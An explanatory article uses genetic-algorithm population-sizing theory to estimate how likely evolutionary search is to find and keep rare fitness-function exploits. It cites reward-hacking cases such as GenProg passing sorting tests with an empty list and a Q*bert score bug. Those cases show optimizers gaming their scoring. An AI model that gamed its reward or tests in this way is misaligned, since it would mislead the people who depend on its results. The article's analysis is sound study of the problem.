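# Population size and the chance of finding rare exploits in evolutionary search

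## What is population-sizing theory, and what does it have to do with exploits?

Population-sizing theory is the mathematics of how many candidate solutions a genetic algorithm should hold and score at once. A genetic algorithm searches by imitating biological evolution. It scores a set of random candidates, then makes new candidates out of the ones that scored best. A set that is too small may lack the pieces of a good solution or lose them by chance, while one that is too large wastes computing time. Researchers worked out most of the theory between the 1970s and the late 1990s to help engineers pick a size that reliably leads to the best-scoring solution.

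Sometimes the best-scoring solution is not what the engineers had in mind, because it scores high through a gap in the scoring rule. Such a solution is called an exploit, or loophole. Population-sizing theory was not developed to study exploits, but it is relevant to how population size affects the chance that a search finds a rare one.

### A genetic algorithm in eight bits

According to Whitley's *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (1994), usually only two main parts of a genetic algorithm depend on the problem. One is the encoding, which turns each candidate into a string of symbols, typically bits. The other is the rule that scores each string, which most of the sizing literature calls the fitness function.

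Take strings of eight bits and split each into two halves. A half with four ones earns 4 points. Any other half earns 3 points minus one for each 1 it contains, so `0000` earns 3, `0100` earns 2, `0110` earns 1 and `1011` earns nothing. The fitness of a string is the sum over its two halves, and the best possible string is `11111111`, with 8 points. Here is a population of four such strings (population size, n, is 4):

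| String | First half | Second half | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: `1111 0110` | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B: `0000 0000` | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C: `0010 1111` | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D: `1011 0100` | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Selection determines which strings become parents. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws two strings at random and keeps the fitter one. If it draws A and D, it keeps A, which scores 5 to D's 2. If it then draws C and D, it keeps C, which scores 6. Crossover then cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the tails. If the cut falls in the middle, A and C produce `11111111`, which scores 8, and `00100110`, which scores 3. Finally, mutation changes each bit with a small probability, typically below 1 percent. The algorithm repeats these steps until it has four new strings, completing one generation.

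Real searches are much larger, and scoring usually takes most of the time. Whitley calculates that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 evaluations take more than a year and cover only about 50 generations of 200 strings. Those 10,000 evaluations are the run's evaluation budget. With a fixed budget, a larger population means fewer generations.

Theorists mostly track patterns within strings rather than whole strings. They write a pattern as a schema, with a star for each position that may hold either value. The schema `1111****` matches all strings that begin with four ones, including string A. The order of a schema, k, is the number of positions it fixes, which is four here. A partition is a set of positions on which patterns compete. For example, the first four positions form a partition with sixteen possible patterns.

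The building block is the one pattern among those sixteen that belongs to the best-scoring string, in this case `1111`. *Designing Efficient and Accurate Parallel Genetic Algorithms* (Cantú-Paz, 1999) counts every other pattern in the partition as incorrect, even one with a high average fitness. When crossover joins `1111` to `1111`, it counts the result as two building blocks of order four, not one of order eight.

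But selection acts on whole strings. Suppose the algorithm draws A and B. In the first partition, A carries the building block and B carries its closest rival, `0000`. B still wins, 6 to 5, because its second half is better. *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems* (Lobo, 2011) uses the same pair of patterns to illustrate how the rest of the string acts as noise in the decision about any one partition. A holds this population's only copy of `1111` in the first partition, so if noise keeps A from becoming a parent, the pattern disappears unless a lucky mutation restores it (D's `1011` is one flip away).

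### Exploits, and three ways to be rare

An exploit is a candidate that scores high on the fitness function without doing what the function's designers wanted. AI safety researchers usually call this reward hacking. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, reports that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has run into it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, describes one exploit found by GenProg. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving patches, and its fitness function counts how many tests a patched program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and it passed the tests because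 an empty list has nothing out of order.

This exploit may not have been rare. Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended solution. "Rare" can also mean at least three different things, and population size matters differently for each.

In the simplest sense, an exploit is rare when a newly generated candidate is unlikely to be the exploit. In the eight-bit example, a random half is `1111` with probability 1/16, and a random string is all ones with probability 1/256. This raises the questions of how large a population must be before it probably contains a copy, and whether size still matters when mutation keeps making new variants, which give the search more draws in every generation.

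An exploit can also be rare in the sense that few runs find it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm that makes new candidates by adding random noise to the current network's parameters. Their main comparison lists three long runs on Q\*bert, whose final networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The high scores in the first run came from a bug. After the player finished the first level in a certain way, the game failed to advance, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

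The chance of any one candidate finding the exploit may have been tiny, even though one run in three found it, because each run scored 798 candidates per iteration for up to thousands of iterations. Three runs are also too few for a reliable estimate. The exploit was unreliable even after training, with the same network getting a low score in 22 of 30 replays. A run can therefore miss an exploit by never generating one, or by generating one and then dropping it after an unlucky score. So it also matters whether an exploit that appears once survives selection.

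In the last sense of "rare", a search can reach the exploit only through several changes. To turn `0000` into `1111` one flip at a time, a search must pass through halves that score 2, 1 and 0, all worse than the starting point. Each flip is ordinary on its own, but the full sequence is rare because selection works against every intermediate form. The question here is how population size affects the survival of those intermediate forms, and whether crossover can assemble the exploit from pieces in different strings.

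### Where the theory came from

The oldest strand of population-sizing theory starts from a gambling problem. A player faces a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays better on average, and can find out which only by playing, though every pull on the worse arm costs money. Holland (1992), in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, first published in 1975, applied this two-armed bandit problem to schemata, the competing patterns among which the algorithm must divide its trials before it is clear which is better. Cantú-Paz considers the resulting bound optimistic because Holland's argument idealizes the algorithm as a cluster of linked bandits.

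Also in 1975, De Jong's dissertation, *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, found that even elementary genetic algorithms beat pure random search on a set of test functions but were easily disturbed by chance effects inside the algorithm. The dissertation also estimated population size from the signal and noise in a problem. According to Cantú-Paz, De Jong did not use the estimate in the experiments that followed, and many later researchers ignored it.

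Fifteen years later, Goldberg and Rudnick returned to the idea in *Genetic Algorithms and the Variance of Fitness* (1990), a report that became a journal article in 1991. They called the noise from the rest of the string "collateral noise" and showed how to calculate it. They then chose a population large enough that the best pattern in a partition would rarely have a lower average score in the sample than the second best. For patterns of order one, strings of 30 to 100 bits and a 10 percent risk of error, this gave populations of 49 to 164, in line with the sizes practitioners had settled on by experiment.

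In 1992 Goldberg, Deb and Clark, in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, developed this into a general sizing equation and tested it on five functions. They described a rough boundary in population size, below which the algorithm makes many wrong decisions and the quality of the result depends on chance or on later repairs by mutation. Above it, the algorithm reliably separates good building blocks from bad ones. To be cautious, they treated a wrong choice in the first generation as final.

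*The gambler's ruin problem, genetic algorithms, and the sizing of populations* (Harik, Cantú-Paz and colleagues, 1997) dropped that simplification. It models the number of copies of a building block over the whole run as a random walk that ends when the building block has either vanished or filled the population. A journal version followed in 1999, and the population-sizing chapter of Cantú-Paz's dissertation, from the same year, builds on this work.

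### What the models cover and what they assume

Goldberg's group did not try to describe a genetic algorithm all at once. Cantú-Paz lists the six parts into which they divided the problem:

1. Know what the algorithm processes, namely building blocks.
2. Choose problems that building blocks can solve.
3. Supply enough building blocks in the initial population.
4. Make sure the necessary ones grow in number.
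5. Mix them properly, so that they end up in the same string.
6. Decide well between competing building blocks.

The sizing models cover only supply and decision (items 3 and 6). For an exploit, supply is whether the population contains the pattern at all, and decision is whether selection favors the strings that carry it. The models leave out growth and mixing, which is a limitation when an exploit's pieces start in different strings.

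The models also rest on a set of simplifying assumptions, which Lobo states most clearly:

- The algorithm draws its initial population at random, and this draw is the only source of building blocks.
- There is no mutation.
- Strings are binary and have a fixed length. The population keeps the same size, and each generation replaces the previous one completely.
- Fitness is a sum of independent contributions, one per partition, and all partitions carry equal weight.
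- Crossover neither creates nor destroys building blocks.

The random-walk model also assumes a constant chance that selection prefers the building block to its closest rival. In a real run, this chance tends to rise because the strings become more alike and the collateral noise shrinks.

Even the eight-bit example breaks some of these rules, because it has mutation and its crossover can break up a run of `1111`. If the cut between A and C falls after the second bit instead of the fourth, the offspring are `11101111` and `00110110`, and neither starts with `1111`. The Q\*bert search fit the rules even less well. It had about 1.7 million real-valued parameters instead of a short binary string, and it used random noise to create new variants.

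Lobo concedes that practical problems rarely meet the conditions, though proper adjustments can relax most of them. Cantú-Paz found that the random-walk model predicted experiments very accurately, but the experiments used artificial test functions, such as counting the ones in a 100-bit string, that were almost guaranteed to fit the assumptions. For real searches, the models are probably more useful for predicting the direction of population size's effect than for choosing how many candidates to use.

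The models do not need to assume that anyone wants the best-scoring string. Cantú-Paz calls a building block correct if it belongs to the string with the highest score. Suppose `11111111` earns its 8 points by triggering a fault in the scoring program. The sizing calculation stays the same, and an engineer who follows it will choose a population large enough to find the fault. Suppose instead that `11111111` is the intended solution and the exploit depends on `0000`. Then `0000` is the rival pattern, and a population large enough for selection to distinguish the two patterns will tend to eliminate it.

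## How large must a population be to contain a rare exploit?

A search must generate an exploit before it can select one. The chance of generating one is easiest to calculate for the first generation, because every string in it is an independent random draw. The supply model covers only this generation.

### The chance of at least one copy

Suppose an exploit needs particular values at k bits and works regardless of the others. Each random bit has the right value half the time, so a random string has all k right with probability 1/2^k. A population of n random strings therefore contains n/2^k copies on average. Lobo and Cantú-Paz both use this number to estimate the initial supply. In the eight-bit example, a population of four strings has an average of 4/2^4 = 0.25 copies of `1111` in the first half.

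The average is not the same as the chance of having a copy, because some populations get several and others get none. One string lacks the pattern with probability 1 − 1/2^k. All n strings lack it with that probability raised to the power n. The chance of at least one copy is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − 1/2^k)^n

With four strings and k = 4, this comes to about 23 percent, so string A was a lucky draw.

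To choose a population size, pick an acceptable failure rate α (the chance of having no copy at all) and solve for n:

n = ln α / ln(1 − 1/2^k) ≈ 2^k × ln(1/α)

For a failure rate of 5 percent, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the population must be large enough to hold about three copies of the pattern on average. Cutting the failure rate to 1 percent raises that to 4.6 copies, which requires a population only about 1.5 times as large, whereas each extra bit in the pattern doubles the required population.

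Take an exploit that needs ten bits, which one random string in 1,024 will have. A population of 100 contains it with a chance of about 9 percent, and a population of 1,000 with a chance of about 62 percent. A 95 percent chance takes about 3,070 strings. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths. (These and the other worked numbers below are original calculations from the formulas, not published results.)

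| Bits needed (k) | Chance at n = 100 | Chance at n = 10,000 | Chance at n = 1,000,000 | Population for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95 |
| 10 | 9.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,070 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.95% | 61% | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 0.00001% | 0.0009% | 0.09% | 3.2 billion |

When the chance that n strings contain a k-bit exploit is small, it is almost exactly n/2^k, so doubling the population doubles it. For a 30-bit exploit, the chance is about one in 100,000 with 10,000 strings and about two in 100,000 with 20,000. Once the population holds about one copy of the exploit on average, the chance grows more slowly than the population. In the ten-bit case, a tenfold increase from 100 strings to 1,000 multiplies the chance by less than seven.

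Increasing the population does little to offset a longer exploit. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold larger population makes up for only about ten more bits. A search with 10 million strings has just under a 1 percent chance of containing a 30-bit exploit, about the same chance as a search with 10,000 strings has of containing a 20-bit one.

A population must be much larger to have a good chance of containing a complete exploit than to contain all of its pieces. In a book chapter on genetic algorithms, Reeves sets only the weaker requirement that each position has a 0 in at least one string and a 1 in at least one other, so that crossover could in principle reach every possible string. All n random strings agree at a given position with probability (1/2)^(n−1), so a population of 17 strings of 50 bits has a more than 99.9 percent chance of meeting this requirement. The chance that those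 17 strings include one particular 50-bit string is about one in 66 trillion.

### From bits to a sampling rate

We rarely know k for a real exploit. Supply depends on the sampling rate, r, which is the chance that one newly generated candidate is the exploit. In the formulas, r replaces 1/2^k, so the chance of at least one copy becomes 1 − (1 − r)^n. A rate of one in a million corresponds to a k of about 20 bits.

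An exploit is easier to find when many different strings trigger the same fault. If an exploit takes 30 bits but 1,024 settings of those bits work, it is sampled as often as a single 20-bit pattern. This helps as much as making the population about a thousand times larger. Exploits such as the sorting program that returns an empty list might be common because there are many ways to write such a program.

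The population needed also depends on how the search creates its first candidates. Reeves notes that some practitioners put known good solutions into the initial population. If those solutions resemble the exploit, r may be far higher than a count of bits suggests, but if they all lack a piece of it, r may be zero. Cantú-Paz found that the required population is inversely proportional to the share of correct building blocks at the start, so doubling that share halves the population needed. Cvetković and Mühlenbein had earlier fitted experimental results for the problem of counting ones in a string, and found that the required population was inversely proportional to the square root of that share.

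*Building-Block Supply in Real-Coded Genetic Algorithms*, by Ahn and Ramakrishna, extended the supply models from bit strings to candidates made of real numbers. If an exploit needs each of six parameters to fall in a particular tenth of its range, for example, its sampling rate under uniform random draws is one in a million. Calculating this rate for the Q\*bert bug would require knowing which of the network's 1.7 million parameters mattered and how precisely they had to be set.

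### Supplying every alternative

So far the pattern has been a known one. But an engineer usually does not know in advance which pattern in a partition is the best, so Goldberg, Sastry and Latoza (2001) set a stronger requirement. They asked for at least one copy of every possible pattern in every partition. Sastry, Goldberg and Kendall, in *Genetic Algorithms*, restate their result, which for binary strings with m partitions is

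n = 2^k (k ln 2 + ln m)

A union bound leads to the same expression. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Here there are m × 2^k patterns, and a random population lacks any given one with a chance of about e^(−n/2^k). The chance that it lacks at least one of them is therefore at most

m × 2^k × e^(−n/2^k)

Setting this equal to the failure rate α and solving for n gives

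n = 2^k (k ln 2 + ln m + ln(1/α))

The published formula omits the third term. A population of exactly the published size lacks one pattern on average and has only about a 37 percent chance of containing them all. That size is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the third term is needed when the failure rate matters.

For a 100-bit string with ten partitions of ten bits each, the published formula gives a population of about 9,460 strings, and a 5 percent failure rate raises this to about 12,500. At the same failure rate, a population needs 3,070 strings to contain one named ten-bit pattern. Supplying all 10,240 patterns takes only about four times as many strings as supplying one, because the required population grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns.

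A population large enough to supply every candidate for the right answer therefore also supplies every exploit that fits inside one partition, whether or not anyone knows the exploit exists. This guarantee does not extend to exploits that span partitions. An exploit that needs all 20 bits of two partitions has only about a 1.2 percent chance of appearing among those 12,500 strings.

An exploit's ten bits could lie anywhere in the string, not just within one partition. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, but the required population grows only with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 30. By the same union bound, about 41,400 random strings are enough to contain every ten-bit pattern at every choice of ten positions, with a failure rate of 5 percent.

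Factors other than supply often determine the population size in practice. Goldberg (2002), in *Ensuring Building Block Supply*, points out that the population needed to decide well between patterns is often larger than the one needed to supply them. In Sastry and Goldberg's model, from *Scalability of Selectorecombinative Genetic Algorithms for Problems with Tight Linkage*, the limiting factor for moderate-to-large problems is mixing, which means bringing building blocks together in one string. The supply formula is therefore best read as a minimum, since a search that meets it has the exploit in its first generation but may still lose it.

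### When the candidates are programs

Genetic programming evolves programs instead of strings of fixed length. A candidate is usually a tree, with functions such as addition at its inner nodes and variables or constants at its leaves. Sastry, O'Reilly and Goldberg (2004) report in *Population Sizing for Genetic Programming Based Upon Decision Making* that population sizes in this field ranged from ten to a million or more, and that there was no practical guide to choosing one.

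Their building blocks are tree fragments, small pieces of program in which some branches may hold anything. A fragment has no fixed position, so one tree can contain many instances of the same competition. The supply formula, which they had derived in 2003, is

n = (1/λ) × 2^k × κ × (ln κ − ln ε)

Here k is the number of functions and leaves that the fragment fixes, κ is the number of alternative fragments of the same shape, λ is the average number of nodes in a tree, and ε is the acceptable failure rate.

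The formula is derived in the same way as the one for strings. For full binary trees, Sastry and colleagues estimate that a tree with λ nodes has about λ/2^k places for a fragment of size k. Each place holds a given alternative with probability 1/κ, so the population contains an average of nλ/(2^k κ) copies, compared with n/2^k for strings. The logarithm comes from requiring all κ alternatives to be present.

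Suppose there are four functions and eight kinds of leaf. A fragment that fixes two functions and one leaf has 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 alternatives. With trees of 64 nodes and a 5 percent failure rate, the formula gives a population of about 126 trees. Doubling the size of the trees would halve that number, because each tree would have twice as many places for the fragment. With 64-node trees, doubling both the functions and the kinds of leaf raises the number of alternatives to 1,024 and the population to about 1,270. Genetic programming typically uses large sets of functions and leaves, so κ is usually much larger than for bit strings.

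But a program can contain code that is not expressed, meaning that it has no effect on the result, such as a branch that never runs. Trees tend to accumulate such code as they grow during a run, which is known as bloat. Sastry and colleagues warn that their supply formula underestimates the population needed when this happens, because it assumes that every fragment in a tree is expressed.

Their 2004 paper uses three artificial problems that differ in how many copies of a building block count. In ORDER, which they had already used in the 2003 supply study, a tree can express a building block only once, however many copies it has. In LOUD, every copy counts. ON-OFF includes a function that can switch off everything below it, and a setting controls how often that happens.

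An exploit that never runs earns no score, so selection cannot act on it. As a rough correction, the required number of trees can be divided by the share of fragments that affect the result. If that share is one in ten, the 126 trees in the example become about 1,260. Larger trees therefore help only as long as the extra code affects the result, and a bloated population may contain many exploits that never run.

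### One named exploit, or any exploit at all

People who ask whether a search will exploit its fitness function usually want to know whether it will find any loophole, since any of them would be a problem. The population needed to find at least one can be much smaller than the population needed to find a particular one. The calculations below are original, use invented sampling rates, and, like the supply model, cover a single random population.

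Suppose the fitness function has 1,000 loopholes, each with a sampling rate of one in a million, and no candidate uses more than one. A population of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing any given loophole. But the combined rate is one in 1,000, so the population contains at least one loophole with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent.

A search is therefore more likely than not to find a loophole, even though each one is rare. Repeated runs would mostly find different loopholes, and an engineer who later examined one might conclude that the search had been extraordinarily lucky. Closing that loophole would leave the chance of finding one at 63 percent. To get the chance below 10 percent, the engineer would have to close about 900 of the 1,000 loopholes.

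The combined rate is the sum of the individual rates only if no candidate triggers more than one loophole. If all 1,000 loopholes came from the same faulty line of scoring code and the same candidates triggered all of them, the combined rate would still be one in a million and the chance 0.1 percent. Real loopholes probably overlap in part, so the sum is an upper limit.

A population also contains many more patterns than strings. Holland estimated that n random strings contain on the order of n³ patterns, and called this implicit parallelism. Cantú-Paz presents a later derivation of the estimate by Goldberg, which gives roughly 22 billion patterns, each spanning at most 20 positions, for 1,024 strings of 100 bits. Most of these patterns are unrelated to any loophole, but their number helps explain why a search can find a fault that nobody thought to look for.

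### Unequal and unknown rates

Loopholes are probably not all equally rare. Suppose instead that one loophole has a rate of one in 1,000 and the other 999 each have a rate of one in a billion. The chance of finding at least one in a population of 1,000 is again about 63 percent, but nearly all of that chance comes from the common loophole. Closing it reduces the chance to 0.1 percent. Two fitness functions can therefore have the same overall risk even though one is easy to repair and the other is almost impossible to repair.

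A range of rates is perhaps more realistic. The next table assumes one loophole at a rate of one in 1,000, ten at one in 10,000, and so on, so that each group has the same combined rate. It gives the average number of different loopholes in a population.

| Loopholes in the group | Sampling rate of each | Found at n = 1,000 | Found at n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
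| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| All | | 3.6 | 26.8 |

The larger population almost always finds the common loophole, but the smaller one often does too. The extra 9,000 strings mostly add rare loopholes. In this example, a larger population changes the kind of exploit found at least as much as it changes the chance of finding one.

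Usually nobody knows the rates, and an average rate can be badly misleading. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 10 percent chance that the fitness function has an easy loophole, with a rate of one in 100, and a 90 percent chance that it has only a loophole with a rate of one in a billion. The average rate is about one in 1,000, which suggests a 63 percent chance of an exploit in a population of 1,000. The actual chance is about 10 percent. It is still about 10 percent in a population of 10,000, because at either size the easy loophole is almost certain to turn up if it exists, and the hard one is very unlikely to. Population size n matters most when the unknown rate is near one in n.

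A trial run with no loopholes does not rule them out in a larger run. If the combined rate of all loopholes is 0.07 percent, a population of 1,000 contains none about half the time, but a population of 10,000 drawn in the same way contains at least one about 99.9 percent of the time. Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a region, because a sample can miss many rare ones.

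## Will an exploit that appears once survive selection?

An exploit that appears once often will not survive selection. Noise from the rest of the string can make selection discard a good pattern, as when string A lost to string B in the eight-bit example.

### How the rest of the string hides a better pattern

Goldberg and colleagues derived the decision probability, p, by comparing two strings, one with the building block and one with its closest rival. The building block is worth d points more than the rival. But each string also has m − 1 other partitions, and the contribution of each varies from string to string with a variance of σ². The difference between the two fitness values therefore has a mean of d and a variance of 2(m − 1)σ², where the 2 is there because both strings bring their own noise. With many partitions, the difference is roughly normally distributed, and it comes out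 in the building block's favor with probability

p = Φ(d / (σ√(2(m − 1))))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Population size does not appear in the formula.

The scoring rule for each half of the eight-bit example is a trap function. A trap function depends only on how many ones its partition contains. The score rises as ones turn into zeros, up to a second-best peak at all zeros, but the highest score belongs to all ones. A search that follows small improvements therefore climbs the wrong peak. (An exploit could sit on either one.)

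In this trap, d is 1 and σ² is about 1.215. With two partitions, the formula gives p = 0.739. The normal approximation has little justification when only one partition supplies the noise, but it is accurate here. Counting all 256 combinations of second halves, and splitting ties evenly, gives 0.740. With twenty partitions, p falls to 0.5585, so the better pattern wins only slightly more than half the time.

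### Sizing a population from its first generation

A population can average out some of this noise. Among n random strings, about n/2^k carry any given pattern of k bits, and averaging over those carriers divides the noise variance by their number. Goldberg and colleagues asked how large n must be for the building block's carriers to have a higher average score than the rival's carriers, except with a small probability α. Sastry and colleagues restate the answer, which for bit strings is

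n = 2c × 2^k × (m − 1) × σ²/d²

The constant c depends on α and is about 2.7 for a 5 percent risk of error. The model treats this first comparison as final. For a string of twenty 4-bit traps, keeping the risk to 5 percent takes a population of about 2,000 strings, although 47 strings are enough for a 95 percent chance that at least one contains a given 4-bit pattern.

Sastry and colleagues adapted the equation to evolved programs. In their version, noise comes only from the other fragments that a tree expresses. Code that never runs adds no noise, but it still raises the population needed. In their ORDER problem, making good decisions required a larger population than supplying the fragments did.

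### The gambler's ruin model

A wrong decision in the first generation is rarely final, because other copies of the pattern usually remain. The random-walk model by Harik and colleagues, which is based on the gambler's ruin problem, allows for this.

The gambler starts with x₀ coins, and the opponent has the other n − x₀. In each round the gambler wins one coin with probability p or loses one with probability q = 1 − p. Play stops when the gambler has 0 or n coins. In the genetic algorithm, the coins are copies of the building block, and each round is a tournament between a carrier and a carrier of the closest rival. The building block is permanently lost if it falls to zero copies, and can no longer be lost once it reaches n.

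Let P(x) be the chance of reaching n from x copies. One round later there are either x + 1 or x − 1 copies, so

P(x) = p × P(x + 1) + q × P(x − 1)

Rearranging gives

P(x + 1) − P(x) = (q/p) × (P(x) − P(x − 1))

Each additional copy therefore improves the odds by q/p times as much as the copy before it did. Adding up these steps, with P(0) = 0 and P(n) = 1, gives the success formula:

P(x₀) = (1 − (q/p)^x₀) / (1 − (q/p)^n)

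(If p is exactly one half, the answer is x₀/n.) Many real tournaments pit two carriers against each other, or two strings without the pattern, and leave the count unchanged. The model can ignore these tournaments because, as Rudolph proves in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, they do not affect the chance of ending at either barrier.

A small advantage is more likely to decide the outcome when there are many copies. In an example from Lobo, the building block has a 0.51 probability of winning each competition and starts in half the population. It takes over about 55 percent of the time in a population of 10 strings and almost always in a population of 1,000.

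To get a sizing equation, Harik and colleagues set x₀ to the average initial supply, n/2^k. They also dropped the denominator, which is close to 1 in a large population. For a failure rate α, this gives

n = 2^k × ln(1/α) / ln(p/q)

When p is close to one half, substituting the formula for p turns this into

n ≈ 2^(k−1) × ln(1/α) × σ√(π(m − 1)) / d

The factor 2^(k−1) reflects the scarcity of long patterns, and σ/d measures the noise relative to the pattern's advantage. The required population now grows with the square root of the number of partitions, so a string with four times as many partitions needs a population about twice as large, rather than about four times as large as under the 1992 equation. For the twenty 4-bit traps, the required population drops from about 2,000 to about 204.

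### How well the model fits experiments

Cantú-Paz tested the model with 100 independent runs at each setting, using pairwise tournaments and no mutation. Each run continued until the population had converged completely. Cantú-Paz then measured the share of partitions that had settled on the building block. One-max, the simplest test problem, scores a string by counting its ones.

| Test problem | Decision probability p | Average copies in 100 random strings | Fit |
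| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-max, 100 bits | 0.5565 | 50 | Close |
| One-max, 500 bits | 0.525 | 50 | Slightly less close |
| One-max, 100 bits, every tenth bit worth 0.8 | 0.5457 | 50 | Conservative |
| One-max, 100 bits, every tenth bit worth 0.6 | 0.5346 | 50 | More conservative than with equal bits |
| Twenty 4-bit traps | 0.5585 | 6.3 | Close |
| Ten 8-bit traps | 0.563 | 0.4 | Close |

(The values of p for the 500-bit and 8-bit problems are calculations from the published variances.)

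Cantú-Paz suspects that the model fits the 500-bit problem less well because crossover cannot mix such long strings thoroughly. Some bits would then spread because of their neighbors rather than their own effect on fitness. In the problems with unequal bits, the model underestimated how often the weaker bits would converge to the correct value. The stronger bits probably converge first, leaving less noise when selection acts on the weaker ones.

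The 8-bit traps required populations in the thousands, while the 4-bit traps required a few hundred. Nearly all of that difference comes from supply, because a random partition holds the right pattern only once in 256 draws for the 8-bit traps, compared with once in 16 for the 4-bit traps. The decision probability doesn't explain the larger populations, since it is slightly higher for the 8-bit problem, which has fewer partitions to create noise.

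### A single copy

For a rare exploit, the natural starting point is x₀ = 1. The success formula then becomes (1 − q/p) / (1 − (q/p)^n). As n grows, the denominator approaches 1, which leaves

survival ≈ 1 − q/p

In a large population, a single copy's chance of surviving selection is about 4 percent at p = 0.51, 20 percent at p = 0.5565 and 99 percent at p = 0.99. Once the population is reasonably large, making it larger does not help a single copy. At p = 0.5565, the chance is 23 percent in a population of 10, and 20 percent in a population of 100 or of a million. In Lobo's example, the large population helped only because it started with more copies.

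A larger payoff does help. Suppose one bit in 100-bit one-max is worth more than one point, while the other 99 are still worth one point each. The next table applies the formulas to a single copy of that bit's better value in a large population.

| Payoff of the bit (d) | Decision probability p | Survival of one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.557 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.612 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.665 | 50% |
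| 5 | 0.761 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.922 | 92% |

An exploit that appears only once will probably vanish if it earns about as much as an ordinary improvement, but will probably survive if it earns ten times as much. Many of the famous exploits are this large. The Q\*bert bug, for example, earned nearly a million points, which would outweigh any noise that the rest of a candidate adds to its score.

Biologists use the same formula for mutations. *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* gives it for one mutant cell that divides r times as fast as its neighbors, with r in place of p/q. For the same reason, most slightly beneficial mutations die out while they are still rare.

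The 1 − q/p figure may be too low for a genetic algorithm that replaces its whole population each generation. Suppose every string enters two tournaments and leaves one copy for each win. If the rest of the string gives both tournaments the same result, the survival chance is exactly 1 − q/p. If the two results are independent, it is 1 − (q/p)², or about 8 percent at p = 0.51 and 36 percent at p = 0.5565. Real runs should fall between these two cases. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a consistent rule of thumb, that a mutant's survival chance is roughly twice its advantage divided by the variance in its number of offspring. Making the results independent halves that variance, which nearly doubles the chance.

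The same exploit is also easier to lose early in a real run than late, because p rises as the run goes on. In 100-bit one-max, if only ten other bits still vary, a one-point advantage gives p = 0.67, and a single copy survives about half the time instead of a fifth.

### When the average is below one copy

The published sizing equation is flawed for rare exploits because it puts the average number of copies into the success formula even when that average is less than one. If the average is 0.1, about 90 percent of populations contain no copy, so selection cannot preserve the exploit in them.

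The correction below is an original calculation, not a published result. In a random population, the number of copies of a rare pattern follows a Poisson distribution very closely. Averaging the success formula over that distribution, for a large population, gives

P = 1 − e^(−(n/2^k)(1 − q/p))

With an average of 0.1 copies and p = 0.99, the published approach gives a 37 percent chance of success. This cannot be right, because the chance of having at least one copy is only 9.5 percent. The corrected chance is about 9 percent. At p = 0.51, the published and corrected chances are nearly the same, at 0.40 and 0.39 percent.

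The error also affects the recommended population size. For a ten-bit exploit and a 5 percent failure rate, the two versions give:

| Decision probability p | Published equation | Corrected for random copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 76,700 | 78,200 |
| 0.5565 | 13,500 | 15,100 |
| 0.99 | 670 | 3,100 |

In the last row, the published equation gives a population of 670 strings, but a population of that size has only a 48 percent chance of containing the exploit. This problem could hardly have shown up in the experiments, because p was below 0.57 in all of them, and in that range the two versions differ by about 12 percent or less.

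When copies are very rare, the corrected formula reduces to the average number of copies times the chance that one copy survives. If an exploit has a sampling rate of one in a million, a population of 10,000 contains it about 1 percent of the time. At p = 0.5565, it appears and then survives about 0.2 percent of the time. Doubling the population doubles both figures only because it supplies more copies.

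### Noisy scores

So far, the same string has always received the same score. In many searches it does not, for instance because a game or a simulation contains random events. Cantú-Paz adds the variance of this scoring noise, σ_N², to the noise from the other partitions:

p = Φ(d / √(2((m − 1)σ² + σ_N²)))

In 100-bit one-max, the scores of random strings have a variance of 25. Scoring noise with the same variance cuts a single copy's chance of survival from 20 percent to 15 percent, and noise with twice that variance cuts it to 12 percent. For a bit worth ten points, the same two noise levels cut the chance from 92 percent to 81 percent and 74 percent. Unlike the noise from other partitions, scoring noise does not shrink as the strings become more alike.

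An exploit can also be unreliable itself. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, an exploit might fail 22 times in 30, like the Q\*bert network. If it wins every tournament when it works and half when it fails, its p is about 0.63, so a single copy survives about 42 percent of the time, no matter how high it scores when it works.

### Tournament size

Larger tournaments have two opposite effects on a single copy. First, a carrier has to beat more rivals at once. Cantú-Paz models this as a reduction in d, and the predictions matched experiments with tournaments of two, four and eight strings. By that calculation, a single copy of an ordinary one-max bit survives 20, 14 and 9 percent of the time, respectively. For a bit worth ten points, going from two strings to eight lowers survival only from 92 to 90 percent.

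Rudolph gets a different result by assuming a fixed error probability, q. In that model, the best string in a tournament usually replaces the worst, but with probability q the worst replaces the best. The chance that a single best copy survives again tends toward 1 − q/p, regardless of tournament size. Which result applies depends on whether extra contestants create extra ways to lose, as they do when the noise comes from the rest of the string.

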